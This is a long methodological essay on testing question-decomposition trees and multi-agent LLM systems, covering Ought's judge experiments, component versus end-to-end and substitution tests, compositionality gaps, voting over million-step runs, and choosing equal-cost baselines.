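In eight of the nine false positives, judges overlooked that part of the claim had no supporting evidence. One such claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a banned film's political statement reach the world. According to the subclaims, the reviewer stressed the film's politics, described its controversial reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. These subclaims are consistent with the claim, but they don't show that the reviewer was excited because of the film's politics. The reviewer was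 actually excited about its artistic treatment of history.

The expert who wrote the rebuttals could not point this out, because a rebuttal had to consist of quotes and no quote states that something is absent. Ought proposed letting rebuttals include claims, which would have their own supporting quotes and rebuttals. It also attributed eight of the nine errors to steps that were too complex, and suggested smaller steps, which require larger trees. In three cases, the supporting quotes were ambiguous or figurative. A 300-character rebuttal would sometimes have supplied the missing context when a 200-character one could not, but in other cases the context was scattered throughout the review.

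Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and trees contributed to eight of the 12 false negatives. For example, some subclaims were more specific than the argument needed, so judges reasonably doubted them and the whole claim failed. Giving the experts feedback, or having a second expert check each tree, could prevent many of these errors.

Six false negatives are harder to fix because the critic conveyed admiration over a whole paragraph without stating it. One review describes how the main character puts up with a racist in the nursing home where she works, a driver whose truck belches smoke, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her new book. The paragraph as a whole is sympathetic to the film, but no single sentence would convince a judge of that. Ought expected larger trees to help because they have room for an argument about what the details imply together. Under the all-steps rule,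 however, a larger tree also has more steps at which a true claim can fail. Larger trees will therefore raise recall only if the smaller steps are so much easier that judges make far fewer mistakes on each.

### Deciding on the analysis in advance

Ought recommended that researchers settle more of a future experiment's design before collecting data, which is called preregistration. *Best Practice* (2026) is guidance for model evaluations from NAAIMES, an international network whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. It also recommends preregistration, along with several trials per question, a power calculation where possible, and a measure of uncertainty with every result.

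The percentile and threshold are the most important settings to choose. Ought chose a threshold in advance, based on earlier work, but found that the new experiment differed too much for it to be useful. A pilot with the same kind of claims, judges and trees avoids that problem. The experimenter can search the pilot data as much as she likes, then apply the chosen settings once to new trees. NAAIMES suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final test, but adds that the absolute number of tuning questions matters more than the percentage. With Ought's 49 trees, that split would leave only 10 to 15 for the test. An experiment that needs 620 claims for its main comparison should add perhaps 100 for the pilot, rather than use three-quarters of the 620 for tuning.

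The number of judgments per step needs to be fixed too. Ought required at least four but collected more when it could. The number strongly affects the 1st percentile, which is close to the lowest credence any judge gave. Suppose each judge has a 3% chance of giving a sound step a credence below the threshold. A true claim with four steps passes about 61% of the time with four judges per step, but about 38% with eight. Extra judges would make the tree look worse, although they add information. The median doesn't have this problem, since more judges only make it more stable.

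Ought also refined the judges' instructions during data collection, for example on how to handle information contamination. It thought the changes had not affected the results. But if judges at one depth mostly worked later than those at the other, the effect of better instructions could be mistaken for an effect of depth. Testing the instructions in the pilot and assigning judgments at both depths in random order would rule this out.

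Ought suspected that its judges disagreed partly because the task was unclear, and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. Arithmetic is a poor test of decomposition, but it is useful for checking the judges and the scoring rule because everyone can agree on which steps are valid. If sound arithmetic steps pass only 90% of the time, the experimenter knows before writing any film claims that a four-step tree will reject about a third of the true ones.

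## Testing single steps and testing whole trees

A component test tests one kind of step while the experimenter fixes or supplies the rest of the tree. For example, she might check whether judges accept sound arithmetic steps. In an end-to-end test, she runs the whole tree and scores only its final answer.

Only an end-to-end test can show that a tree answers its root questions, but if the answer is wrong, the score doesn't show which node failed. Component tests find weak steps with little effort, but steps that work alone may not work together. Ought's film-review study was closer to a set of component tests, because no judge had to cope with another judge's mistake. Judges of a root claim assumed that every subclaim was true, and a scoring rule then rejected any tree with even one weak step.

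### Ought's reading game

In 2019, Ought tried to test whole trees with a game about Pitchfork album reviews. The root question was what the reviewer thought of the album. An honest expert and a malicious one, who had both read the review, each proposed an answer. The judge didn't know which expert was which and had to choose between the answers within limits of 650 characters and six questions.

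Both experts answered each question, and a different judge, following the same rules, decided which answer was honest. That judge could ask questions too, so the tree kept growing until it reached judges who chose without asking any. The experts could mislead in many ways, but they weren't allowed to lie about a quote or its position in the review.

In a made-up example, the honest expert says the reviewer liked the songs but not the production, and the malicious expert says the reverse. The judge asks what the reviewer thought of the production. The honest expert answers "muddy", the malicious expert answers "warm", and each supplies a quote. If a second judge can tell from the quotes that "muddy" is the honest answer, the first judge can use it to choose between the experts' original answers at the root.

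This game produced the tree that 22 participants failed to finish in more than two months, which had 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments. If every judge asks six questions, a tree has 42 sub-questions at depth 2, and a third level adds 216 more. Even if the tree had been finished, it would have produced only one choice between two answers. Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

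### Two ways to make trees smaller

Ought had the same problem in 2018, when SAT questions took too long to finish in a one-hour session. It solved this by letting oracles answer the sub-questions it thought least informative, which left participants more time for the harder branches.

When an experiment replaces some branches of a tree with oracles, it doesn't test whether bounded workers could handle those branches. The experimenter thinks they could, but an unexpected failure there would stay hidden. Oracles also tend to write clearer answers than bounded workers would, which makes the parent node's task easier. Success with oracles therefore shows only that the tree works when those branches return good answers.

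She can check part of this assumption by giving a random sample of the oracles' questions to bounded workers. If the workers get 20 out of 20 right, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper limit). At that rate, a tree with three such branches would have at least one bad answer more than a third of the time.

Ought also noticed that using oracles led towards factored evaluation. If oracles summarise most of the tree, someone has to choose which branches to expand. The strictest test gives that choice to an adversary who wins by finding a case where decomposition fails. The malicious expert in the reading game has much the same role.

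In the second shortcut, Most Interesting Branch, the experts agree on one path down the tree to explore and yield to each other's answers everywhere else. At depth 2, this requires three judges, compared with 43 in a full tree with six questions per judge.

This shortcut gives up evidence about ordinary mistakes across a large tree. If each judge independently errs 5% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 14% with three judges and 89% with 43. Not every error changes the root answer, but the short path leaves out most of the places where one could occur. The shortcut also depends on the experts' skill. A malicious expert who overlooks the most confusing part of the review will agree to an easy path, and the judges will look more reliable than they are. Misleading answers that are harmless individually but add up across several branches may never be examined.

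When Ought turned to strategies devised by its own employees, it planned to start with single-layer trees and establish robust guarantees at each step before adding another layer. But a guarantee for one layer carries over to the next only if it covers the inputs that the next layer will receive. Suppose that judges choose correctly 95% of the time when all six sub-answers are right. If judges with the same accuracy supply those sub-answers, all six will be right only 74% of the time. The single-layer test doesn't measure how judges perform in the other 26% of cases unless the experimenter plants wrong sub-answers and records how often the judge still chooses correctly.

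Ensembling, which means giving the same node to several workers and combining their answers, reduces the problem. Ought was exploring it so that a malicious expert would never win just because someone made an avoidable mistake. If the judges' errors are independent, a majority vote of three judges per sub-question would get all six sub-answers right 96% of the time.

### Replacing one step with correct answers

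Component and end-to-end tests are most informative when the experimenter runs both and compares the results. Suppose a tree has five steps, all of which must be right, and each is right 90% of the time in a component test. If the steps are independent, the tree should succeed about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). An end-to-end success rate of 45% would suggest that the steps interact.

The extra failures behind this shortfall must come from trees in which the earlier answers counted as correct. Errors that spread from one step to the next can't explain them, because a tree whose first step is wrong has already failed, however many later steps go wrong as a result. The most likely reason is that an answer can be correct and still leave out something the next worker needs.

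Before looking for such answers, she should check that the difference isn't due to chance. With 100 trees, the standard error of the observed 45% is 5 points. The predicted 59% is also uncertain. If all five steps are of the same kind and the 90% comes from 100 attempts, the 90% has a standard error of 3 points, and multiplying the five steps together gives the prediction a standard error of about 10 points. The 14-point shortfall could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 attempts, the prediction's standard error falls to about 3 points, and the shortfall is hard to attribute to chance.

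A substitution test can then show which step is responsible. The experimenter replaces the answers from one kind of step with correct ones, reruns everything that depends on them, and measures the change in the final score. If step 3 were as good inside the tree as in its component test, correcting its answers would raise the score from 45% to 50%. If the score rises to 65% instead, step 3 gives a usable answer in only 45/65, or 69%, of the cases where the other steps succeed.

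Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, ran a related test in which they restored missing information instead of supplying answers. They had the language model Gemma 3 12B solve mathematics problems in four fixed stages. The model solved 15% of the problems when each stage after the first saw only the previous stage's output, and 55.5% when those stages also saw the original problem. It solved 79.5% in a single undivided call. Hiding the original problem from later stages therefore accounts for 40.5 of the 64.5 percentage points that the model lost.

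They also gave the original problem back to one stage at a time. In a pipeline where one stage reduced the problem to a list of quantities, showing the problem to the next stage recovered 23.5 of the 25 points that full access recovered. Showing it instead to the stage that wrote the list lowered the score by 2.5 points. Such a list can have every number right but leave out that one number is twice another, so it would pass a component test. In a different pipeline, an instruction to keep the relationships between quantities cut the loss from 36.5 points to 7.

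A substitution test measures the value of perfect answers at a step, which may differ from the value of somewhat better ones. In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) tested a customer-service agent with four modules. They replaced each module's output in turn with that of a stronger model and found that the module that chooses the next tool contributed most to failures. Yet adding examples of corrected mistakes to that module's prompt made two of three agents perform worse. The same treatment tended to help when applied to the module that rewrites the customer's request. Yoon and Kim hypothesize that later modules had adapted to the earlier module's typical errors. One caveat is that their scores come from a model acting as judge. For decomposition experiments, these results suggest rerunning the whole tree after repairing a step, even one that a substitution test identified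 as the weakest.

### When the parts are right and the whole is wrong

Press and colleagues (2022) made an early measurement of this problem in single language models. They asked GPT-3 models questions that required two facts, and found that the models often failed even when they could supply each fact separately. They called this the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirms the finding with newer models and defines the gap as the share of examples on which a model gets both parts right but the whole wrong.

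Published gaps are not always comparable, because they can be calculated in different ways. Suppose a model answers both parts correctly on 80 of 100 questions, and the whole question correctly on 48 of those 80 and on 3 of the other 20. It fails the whole question on 32 of the 80 questions whose parts it knew, so the gap is 32% of all questions, or 40% of those 80. Subtracting the 51 whole questions it got right from the 80 gives a gap of 29 points. *AgentCoMa* (2025), a test that combines a commonsense step with a mathematical one, reports an average gap of 29%, with whole-question accuracy of 51%. The gap was as large for reasoning models as for the others.

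Unreliable knowledge of the parts can also create a gap between a model's scores on the parts and on the whole question. If a model gets each of two parts right 60% of the time, it will get both right on about 36 of 100 questions in a single test. When it tries those 36 again as whole questions, it will get both parts right on only about 13, even if it combines them perfectly. *Composition Collapse* (2026) therefore requires evidence that the model stably knows each fact, which excludes 15–44% of the cases that a simpler check would accept. Experimenters should likewise test each node of a tree several times.

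Decomposition may help with a compositionality gap because a tree can ask for the parts separately, but someone still has to combine the answers. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave six models a list of intermediate steps for 354 mathematics problems, and then the correct answers to those steps as well. On 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model could solve every tested step separately but never solved the whole problem, even with this help. Removing apparent grading errors lowered the range to 24–37%.

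Those percentages don't apply to mathematics problems in general, because the researchers selected problems that a small model failed as a whole but could solve in steps. They counted a step as solved if one of eight attempts was right, and they left out the final step because its answer is essentially the answer to the problem. The model may have failed some problems simply because it couldn't do that final step, which the root worker performs in a decomposition tree. A component test of a tree therefore has to include the combining nodes, even though they are the hardest to test without giving away the answer.

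### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a component test to plan a very long run. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, until the whole stack is on the third peg. With 20 disks this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the researchers allowed no errors.

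Each call to the model produced one move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but none of the earlier history. The model replied with its move and the resulting position, which the program passed to the next call.

The program asked for each move repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes go to the same alternative, which is the worst case. The chance that all s moves are right is then

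**P(no errors) = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ**

If the model errs on one move in a thousand, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues measured, a million-move run has almost no chance of success at k = 1. The chance is 35% at k = 2 and 99.9% at k = 3.

Before starting, they estimated error rates for several models on a random sample of moves, and used these to choose k and project the cost. In two runs of GPT-4.1 mini on 10,000 sampled moves, the model got no move wrong both times, which suggested that voting would work. They chose that model with k = 3 and completed the puzzle without an error.

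The program also discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Error rates rose to around 10% when replies passed about 700 tokens, and discarding replies this way reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one move needed 18 votes, so errors were not equally likely on every move. The formula assumes that they are, and a few moves much harder than that one could have ruined the run.

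The sample was a good guide because the full run gave the model the same kind of input. Voting kept the position correct, so the model never had to continue from an earlier mistake. The million correct moves show that voting can remove nearly all the errors from a long series of similar steps, though one successful run can't show that the chance of success was 95% rather than, say, 70%.

### Tasks whose steps are not known in advance

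The prompt supplied the strategy, so the million-step run tested whether workers can carry out a decomposition. Meyerson and colleagues call this ability execution and distinguish it from the insight needed to find a strategy. Each worker also knew the goal and saw the complete position, so the run provides little evidence about workers who see only part of a problem.

In a smaller experiment, the model found its own steps. In some calls it proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler tasks and combine the results, and in others it voted on the proposals. The system then handled each part the same way, up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. This shows that voting can also be used to choose the steps, but multiplication has a well-known decomposition that the model may have recalled.

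Open-ended questions make voting harder. Two workers can split a question in different but equally good ways, and a program that looks for identical answers counts this as disagreement. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to recognise equivalent answers, which adds another step that can fail. Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than any wrong one. If only 40% of workers see that a claim lacks support and the rest make the same mistake, waiting for a lead of three votes lowers the chance of the right verdict to 23%.

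Choosing good sub-questions also seems to matter more than answering them well. Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, built a search system in which one model splits a question, others look up the answers, and a fixed model writes the final reply. Using better models to split questions raised accuracy by about 11 points across the range they tested, while using better models for the searches raised it by only about 2.6. Testing only the searches would therefore miss the main source of failure in such a system.

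Workers that choose their own steps may not take the ones the experimenter tested. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) compares agents on single stages of an analysis and on the whole analysis. With minimal instructions for the whole task, agents kept only the first and last stages in every trial, and merged the rest or replaced them with simpler, less accurate methods. In a fuller version of the task, they made basic formatting errors that didn't occur in the single-stage tests.

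Long tasks can also be harder than results on short tasks would suggest. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected over 3,100 agent runs on web, operating-system, database and robotics tasks. As they added subtasks, success at first held steady or declined gradually, and then dropped sharply. If the error rate per subtask were constant, each added subtask would lower success by the same proportion, so a forecast that assumed this and used only the shortest tasks would have been too optimistic. Part of the drop may come from combining subtasks, which creates extra work, such as checking that a later action hasn't undone an earlier one.

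An experimenter can test whether component results predict how whole trees perform on her own kind of question. She first runs trees of depth 1 and measures how often workers split questions well, answer the sub-questions correctly and combine the answers correctly. To score a split without requiring one particular set of sub-questions, she can have an oracle answer the sub-questions, then check whether an unbounded worker can reach the right conclusion from those answers. She then writes down a forecast for depth 2 before running those trees. If the forecast is accurate, she has some reason to trust a forecast for depth 3.

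### Finding where a long run went wrong

When a long run fails, researchers can try to trace the error back through the log. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read the logs of 95 failed runs by teams of agents and identify where each fault began. The median fault began 18% of the way through the run. People had already labelled the decisive step in 88 of the runs. In 37 of those, the model placed the fault before that step, usually because an earlier plan or list of facts already contained the mistake.

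In 72% of the failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run ended, but in nearly 90% of those runs no agent acted on it. The researchers had no second set of human annotations to check these judgments. If the judgments are roughly right, the agents could have avoided many of the failures with information they already had. In a decomposition tree, the contradicting evidence may be at a node that the mistaken worker never sees, so early errors could be even harder to correct.

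Early faults can also be hard to find automatically. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) tests methods for identifying the step that caused a failure. For one agent system, Magentic-One, the methods identified the right step in 8% of cases when the fault was in the first third of the run, compared with 52% in the last third. For two other systems, accuracy was about the same wherever the fault occurred. Substitution avoids some of this guesswork, because the experimenter can correct the suspected step, rerun the later ones and see whether the answer changes.

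Successful runs are worth examining too. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that 36.9% of successful runs contained errors. A tree can therefore score better than the product of its step accuracies, either because a later worker corrects a mistake or because the mistake doesn't affect the answer.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures dependence between steps by dividing the chance of an error after a wrong step by the chance of an error after a correct one. A ratio of 1 means that an error makes the next one no more likely. A higher ratio can mean that errors spread or that some tasks are harder at every step. Planting an error in a run that was going well distinguishes these explanations because the task stays the same.

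Sometimes no worker caused the failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that a content filter had stopped the agent in charge in 26 of 58 Magentic-One runs. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset's labels named an agent other than the one in charge as the cause in 21 of those 25 runs. An experimenter who finds a wrong answer at the root of a tree should check that a worker wrote it before concluding anything about decomposition.

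## Counting cost and choosing an equal-cost baseline

Forty workers who each spend 90 seconds on a question do an hour of work in total. If their tree beats one worker who had 90 seconds, the reason could be how they divided the question or just the extra 58.5 minutes. To tell which, the experimenter needs an equal-cost baseline, which is an undecomposed method given the same total resources as the tree. She first has to decide which resources to count.

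### What to count

| Measure | Question it suits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Worker minutes | Could a supervisor pay people to do this? | Differences in skill |
| Model calls | How many separate judgments does an answer take? | The length of each call |
| Output and reasoning tokens | Does dividing the work beat letting the same model write more? | Text that several workers read again |
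| Input tokens | How much rereading does the division cause? | Thinking |
| Money | Which method is better on a fixed budget? | Future price changes |
| Elapsed time | Will the answer arrive in time? | The number of people at work |
| Hours of experts, oracles and designers | Could the method run without them? | How rare their knowledge is |

The last row is the easiest to forget. In Mosaic, Ought gave oracles unlimited budgets, so a tree's time budget did not include their work. The count of judgments in Ought's film-review experiment also leaves out the hours experts spent on the trees. In that experiment, the depth-2 trees used 4.5 times as many judgments as the depth-1 trees, for a small difference in accuracy. An equal-cost comparison would have collected more judgments on each depth-1 tree.

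In experiments with language models, the result can depend on whether the budget counts tokens read or tokens written. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared a single customer-service agent with a team of three. In their pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Matching total tokens would mostly have penalized the team for reading the same instructions several times, so they set the budget in tokens written, including hidden reasoning, and reported the rest separately.

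Token counts are also a poor way to compare the cost of different models, because a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) ranks by skill and cost AI agents that play board games. In ten games, no rival was both better and cheaper in dollars than GPT-5.6 Luna running in the Codex software. This held in only three games when the comparison used tokens instead of dollars. Dollars are more useful to someone choosing a system to buy, while token counts work well for comparisons in which every worker is the same model.

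### The size of a full tree

If every node above the bottom asks b sub-questions, there are b nodes one level below the root, b² two levels below it, and so on. Adding up the levels of a full tree of depth d gives

**N = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1)**

A tree with three sub-questions per node (b = 3) and three levels below the root (d = 3) has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 nodes, which take one hour at 90 seconds each. Someone must also combine the answers at the 13 nodes above the bottom level. If each combination takes another 90 seconds, the total is about 80 minutes. Adding a fourth level makes 121 nodes and three hours of work, before any combining. Keeping three levels but using six sub-questions per node makes 259 nodes and six and a half hours, also before combining.

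Elapsed time can be much shorter than total work time. If 27 workers are available at once, the questions pass down through four levels and the answers come back up through three. Those seven turns of 90 seconds take ten and a half minutes. A supervisor in a hurry might accept 80 minutes of work to get an answer that quickly.

Ought's experience with reading questions was in the same range. Dividing the questions turned 5 to 10 minutes of work into at least one to two hours, which is 6 to 24 times as long, depending on which ends of the ranges are compared. Ought did not specify whether it meant worker time or elapsed time, which matters a great deal in a session with seven to ten people. Worker time seems more likely, because one session covered five root questions in an hour, which comes to at most 1.4 to 2 hours of work per question. With the same total working time, a small crowd could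 have read the whole passage and answered separately.

### What each baseline isolates

**One long attempt** gives a single worker the tree's whole budget. It tests whether the worker needed the task divided or just needed more time. This is easy to arrange with people, but models often stop long before they have used their budget. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes a baseline in which one model could write ten times the usual number of tokens and was told to try several approaches and verify its work, but every model stopped early. On a set of hard exam questions, a Qwen model scored 66.7% with 619 tokens, while a debate among models scored 60.7% with 17,401. This shows that the debate was a bad use of tokens on those questions. If the long attempt had scored lower, however, the experimenter could not have known whether the model would have done better by using the other 16,800 tokens.

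**Many attempts with a vote** can be scaled to any budget. This baseline separates the effect of dividing a question from the effect of asking many workers, which can be large. In the earlier example, a bounded worker answers 55% of questions correctly and a tree answers 73%. Suppose the tree has 40 nodes and the questions are yes-or-no. If 40 bounded workers each answer the root question, with an independent 55% chance of being right on every question, the majority is right about 73.5% of the time. The tree would then have recovered half the gap with no benefit from decomposition. Real voters make some of the same errors, which lowers this figure, so the experimenter has to run the vote rather than calculate its accuracy.

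**One worker with full context** does all the steps of the tree without isolating them from each other. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), Qwen-3 8B running a workflow called AFlow solved 86.8% of the HumanEval programming problems when each step was a separate call with no memory of earlier calls, and 90.5% when one agent did all the steps in a single conversation. The single agent used about as many output tokens but 42% more input tokens, because its conversation kept growing. With a shorter workflow, the scores were nearly equal, at 87.0% and 87.4%.

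We should not expect a tree of isolated workers to beat a worker with full context. The difference in their performance measures how much is lost through isolation. If each voter is a bounded worker, the vote keeps the isolation but removes the division of labour, so a tree that cannot beat it has shown no benefit from dividing the task.

A system and its baseline rarely use exactly the same amount of a resource, and they don't have to. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a rule for comparing systems whose parts communicate with baselines whose parts do not. An experimenter can claim a gain only if the baseline used at least as much of the chosen resource as the system, and can rule one out only if the baseline used no more. If a vote uses half as much as the tree and does better, that rules out a gain. If the tree does better, then before claiming a gain the experimenter has to add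 votes until the baseline uses at least as much as the tree. She must also name the resource before she sees any results, so that she can't pick whichever measure favours the tree.

### How many attempts equal one tree

Suppose a tree has 40 nodes and each uses 2,000 tokens, counting both input and output. The total is 80,000 tokens, enough for 16 single attempts at 5,000 tokens each.

Now suppose that an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token, and that each node reads 1,600 tokens and writes 400. In units of one output token, a node costs 1,600/5 + 400 = 720, and the tree costs 28,800. The number of attempts this pays for depends on what a single attempt does with its 5,000 tokens:

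| Single attempt | Cost of one attempt | Attempts for the price of the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 2,000, writes 3,000 | 3,400 | 8 |
| Reads 4,500, writes 500 | 1,400 | 20 |

So the fair baseline may be a vote of 8, 16 or 20 attempts. Many providers also charge less for input they have recently processed. If the experimenter paid for the 4,500-token document only once, the tree's price would cover 55 attempts. Yang and Shi calculated that pricing every input token at the full rate would have overstated the cost of their Gemini agents by 42%.

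It is a common mistake to give the vote as many attempts as the other system has workers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out the right number for a debate in which K models answer, read each other's latest messages and answer again, for T rounds in all. If r is the share of an attempt's tokens that the model writes, one debate costs as many tokens as

**k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r**

attempts. The first term counts the KT answers. The second counts the reading, since in every round after the first, each of the K models reads K − 1 messages. With five models and three rounds, k is 23 if r = 0.2. In his own experiment the debate used as many tokens as 22 attempts, so a vote of five would have had less than a quarter of the debate's budget.

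Passing answers on takes less work in a tree, because only the worker at the parent node reads each answer. This work therefore grows in proportion to the number of nodes rather than to its square.

### Padding, and an early experiment with GPT-3

A model that writes out its steps processes more tokens than one that answers at once, so it does more computation. EleutherAI tried to control for this in an experiment where GPT-3 was given ten examples and then evaluated nested expressions such as (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1. In one condition GPT-3 wrote every simplification, and in another it gave only the result. In a third it also gave only the result, but EleutherAI put enough spaces before the equals sign to make the text as long as in the first condition.

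| Levels of nesting | With steps (%) | Direct (%) | Direct, padded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35 | 15.40 | 13.90 |
| 2 | 39.45 | 4.40 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 17.20 | 1.60 | 1.45 |

The extra length did not help at all, so the larger number of tokens is unlikely to explain the 51-point advantage at the first level. But padding equalises less than it seems to. GPT-3 passes each token through a fixed number of layers. When it has written "18 + 7", it can start again at the first layer with 18 already worked out. A row of spaces gives it more positions to compute in, but no way to write down a result and build on it. Little in GPT-3's training would have taught it to use blank space for calculation, and the slightly lower scores suggest that the spaces interfered. The spaces were also part of the input, which a model can process all at once and providers usually charge less for than output.

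EleutherAI did not report a vote among direct answers, which would have been a more demanding control. Even at 15% accuracy, the right number could be the most common answer if the wrong ones are spread out, and a vote would then do much better than a single attempt.

In this task GPT-3 wrote all its steps in one context, so the result is evidence about written reasoning more than about isolated workers. In a second task, which was closer to a tree, GPT-3 had to evaluate functions defined in terms of earlier functions, using one kind of prompt to list the values it needed and another to combine them. It got 22.0% right at depth 1, compared with 2.8% when answering directly. At depth 3 it got only 0.9% right, and the direct method got none. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with depth, so the tree needed many more of them at depth 3 for a smaller gain in accuracy. On harder word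 problems from the MathQA dataset, with five options each, GPT-3 scored between 20.8% and 22.5%, hardly better than guessing, whether or not its examples included worked solutions.

### Teams of agents at equal token budgets

Most of the recent equal-cost comparisons involve multi-agent systems, in which several model calls with different roles exchange messages. These systems resemble decomposition trees, but each call usually receives the whole question.

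In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one model and five kinds of team the same cap on reasoning tokens. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two datasets whose answers require several linked facts. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps that workers carried out one after another. In the parallel team, workers handled separate subtasks at the same time, as in a tree of depth 1. The table gives average accuracy over four models and both datasets.

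| Cap on reasoning tokens | One model (%) | Sequential team (%) | Parallel subtasks (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 37.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.0 |

The teams led only at the smallest cap, 100 tokens, and part of that lead came from a failure to enforce the cap. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, the single model reportedly used 84 tokens and scored 36.8%, while the sequential team reportedly used 281 and scored 65.4%. This one case accounts for almost half of the sequential team's average lead at that cap.

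At the largest cap, 10,000 tokens, the single model again used fewer tokens than the team. On FRAMES, Qwen3-30B working alone used an average of 1,307 tokens and scored 26.3%, while the parallel team used 3,001 and scored 24.4%. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, this is still good evidence against a gain from the team, because the single model used fewer tokens. Tran and Kiela also could not check Gemini's figures. With a cap of 10,000, Google's interface reported 1,687 reasoning tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, but the visible reasoning was only about 359 tokens.

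Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. Messages can't carry more information about the answer than their senders had, so a single model that saw everything and used it perfectly could match a team by writing the same messages itself and acting on them. Real models use long or messy contexts imperfectly, so a team may do better. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of Qwen3's written reasoning on MuSiQue with random tokens, the single model still led, 24.3% to 21.7%. When they replaced 70%, the sequential team led, 22.5% to 20.0%.

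Comparisons between debate and voting show a similar pattern. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) covers 23 small models. Three models debating for three rounds beat a single model by 3.3 points on school mathematics and 6.6 on exam questions, but the advantage disappeared against a vote of nine independent answers. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate beats voting only slightly on average under a matched ceiling. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) offers a simple explanation. When the total window is fixed, the tokens a model uses to read its peers' messages leave fewer for its own reasoning. Reading helps only if the messages contain something the model could not have worked out with those tokens.

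The choice of baseline has probably made many published teams look better than they are. In the tables of nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons where a team beat a single attempt and the study also reported a vote or similar baseline. In 53 of them, the team did not beat that second baseline. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the proportion is weak evidence about the literature as a whole.

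### Tasks that split well

Results vary more when agents use tools. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. On a financial research task, teams with a coordinator scored 63.1% and single agents scored 34.9%. One agent could study company filings while others looked at news and operations. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, single agents scored 56.8% and teams scored between 17.0% and 34.6%. Crafting an object took a few moves that depended on each other, and dividing them among agents mostly added messages between the agents.

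The financial result is the best evidence here that division can help, but the budgets may not have been equal. Kim, Gu and colleagues say all systems were matched at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens. But they report 67.7 successes per thousand tokens for single agents and 21.5 for coordinated teams, although the two succeeded about equally often overall. The matched budget and these success rates can both be right only if the teams used about three times as many tokens of some kind other than reasoning tokens. A single agent with three times the budget might have closed part of the financial gap.

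Yang and Shi enforced their budget during each conversation. Their agents handled a simulated customer's requests to an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The team consisted of a coordinator who spoke to the customer, an agent who used the database and an adviser on company policy. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as the single agent needed for a fairly long conversation (the 75th percentile). It still scored 28 points lower than the single agent on average (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). GPT-5 mini resolved 76% of the shop's cases alone and 48% as a team, which wrote about five times as much. In a further test without the token limit, on three cases where the single agent was weak, the team at best matched its score, using 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens.

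The team's coordinator could not see the tool descriptions, a flaw that designers of decomposition trees will recognise. As a result, the database agent could not carry out about three-quarters of the coordinator's orders as written. Yang and Shi treat this as a drawback of dividing the work in their design. In a small trial, showing the coordinator the descriptions raised the share of orders carried out as written from about 25% to 72%, but they did not repeat the main experiment with this change. The main result is therefore strong evidence against this team but weaker evidence against teams whose members know what the others can do.

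Extra components can also look useful because they add computation. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) tests web-browsing agents that store lessons from earlier tasks. With all three models, a plain agent that could take 15 steps had the highest average success. It also used fewer tokens in those 15 steps than the agents with added modules used in 10.

### When no worker has all the evidence

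In all of these comparisons, the single model had all the evidence. One test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi instead split the evidence among the workers, as a decomposition experiment does. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. All five received the same four criteria favouring the wrong candidate. Six other criteria favoured the right one, but each copy received only two of them.

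| Method | Tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One call with all the evidence | 777 | 92.5 |
| Vote of 30 calls, each with one copy's share of the evidence | 23,002 | 1.0 |
| Debate among five copies with different shares | 23,604 | 18.2 |
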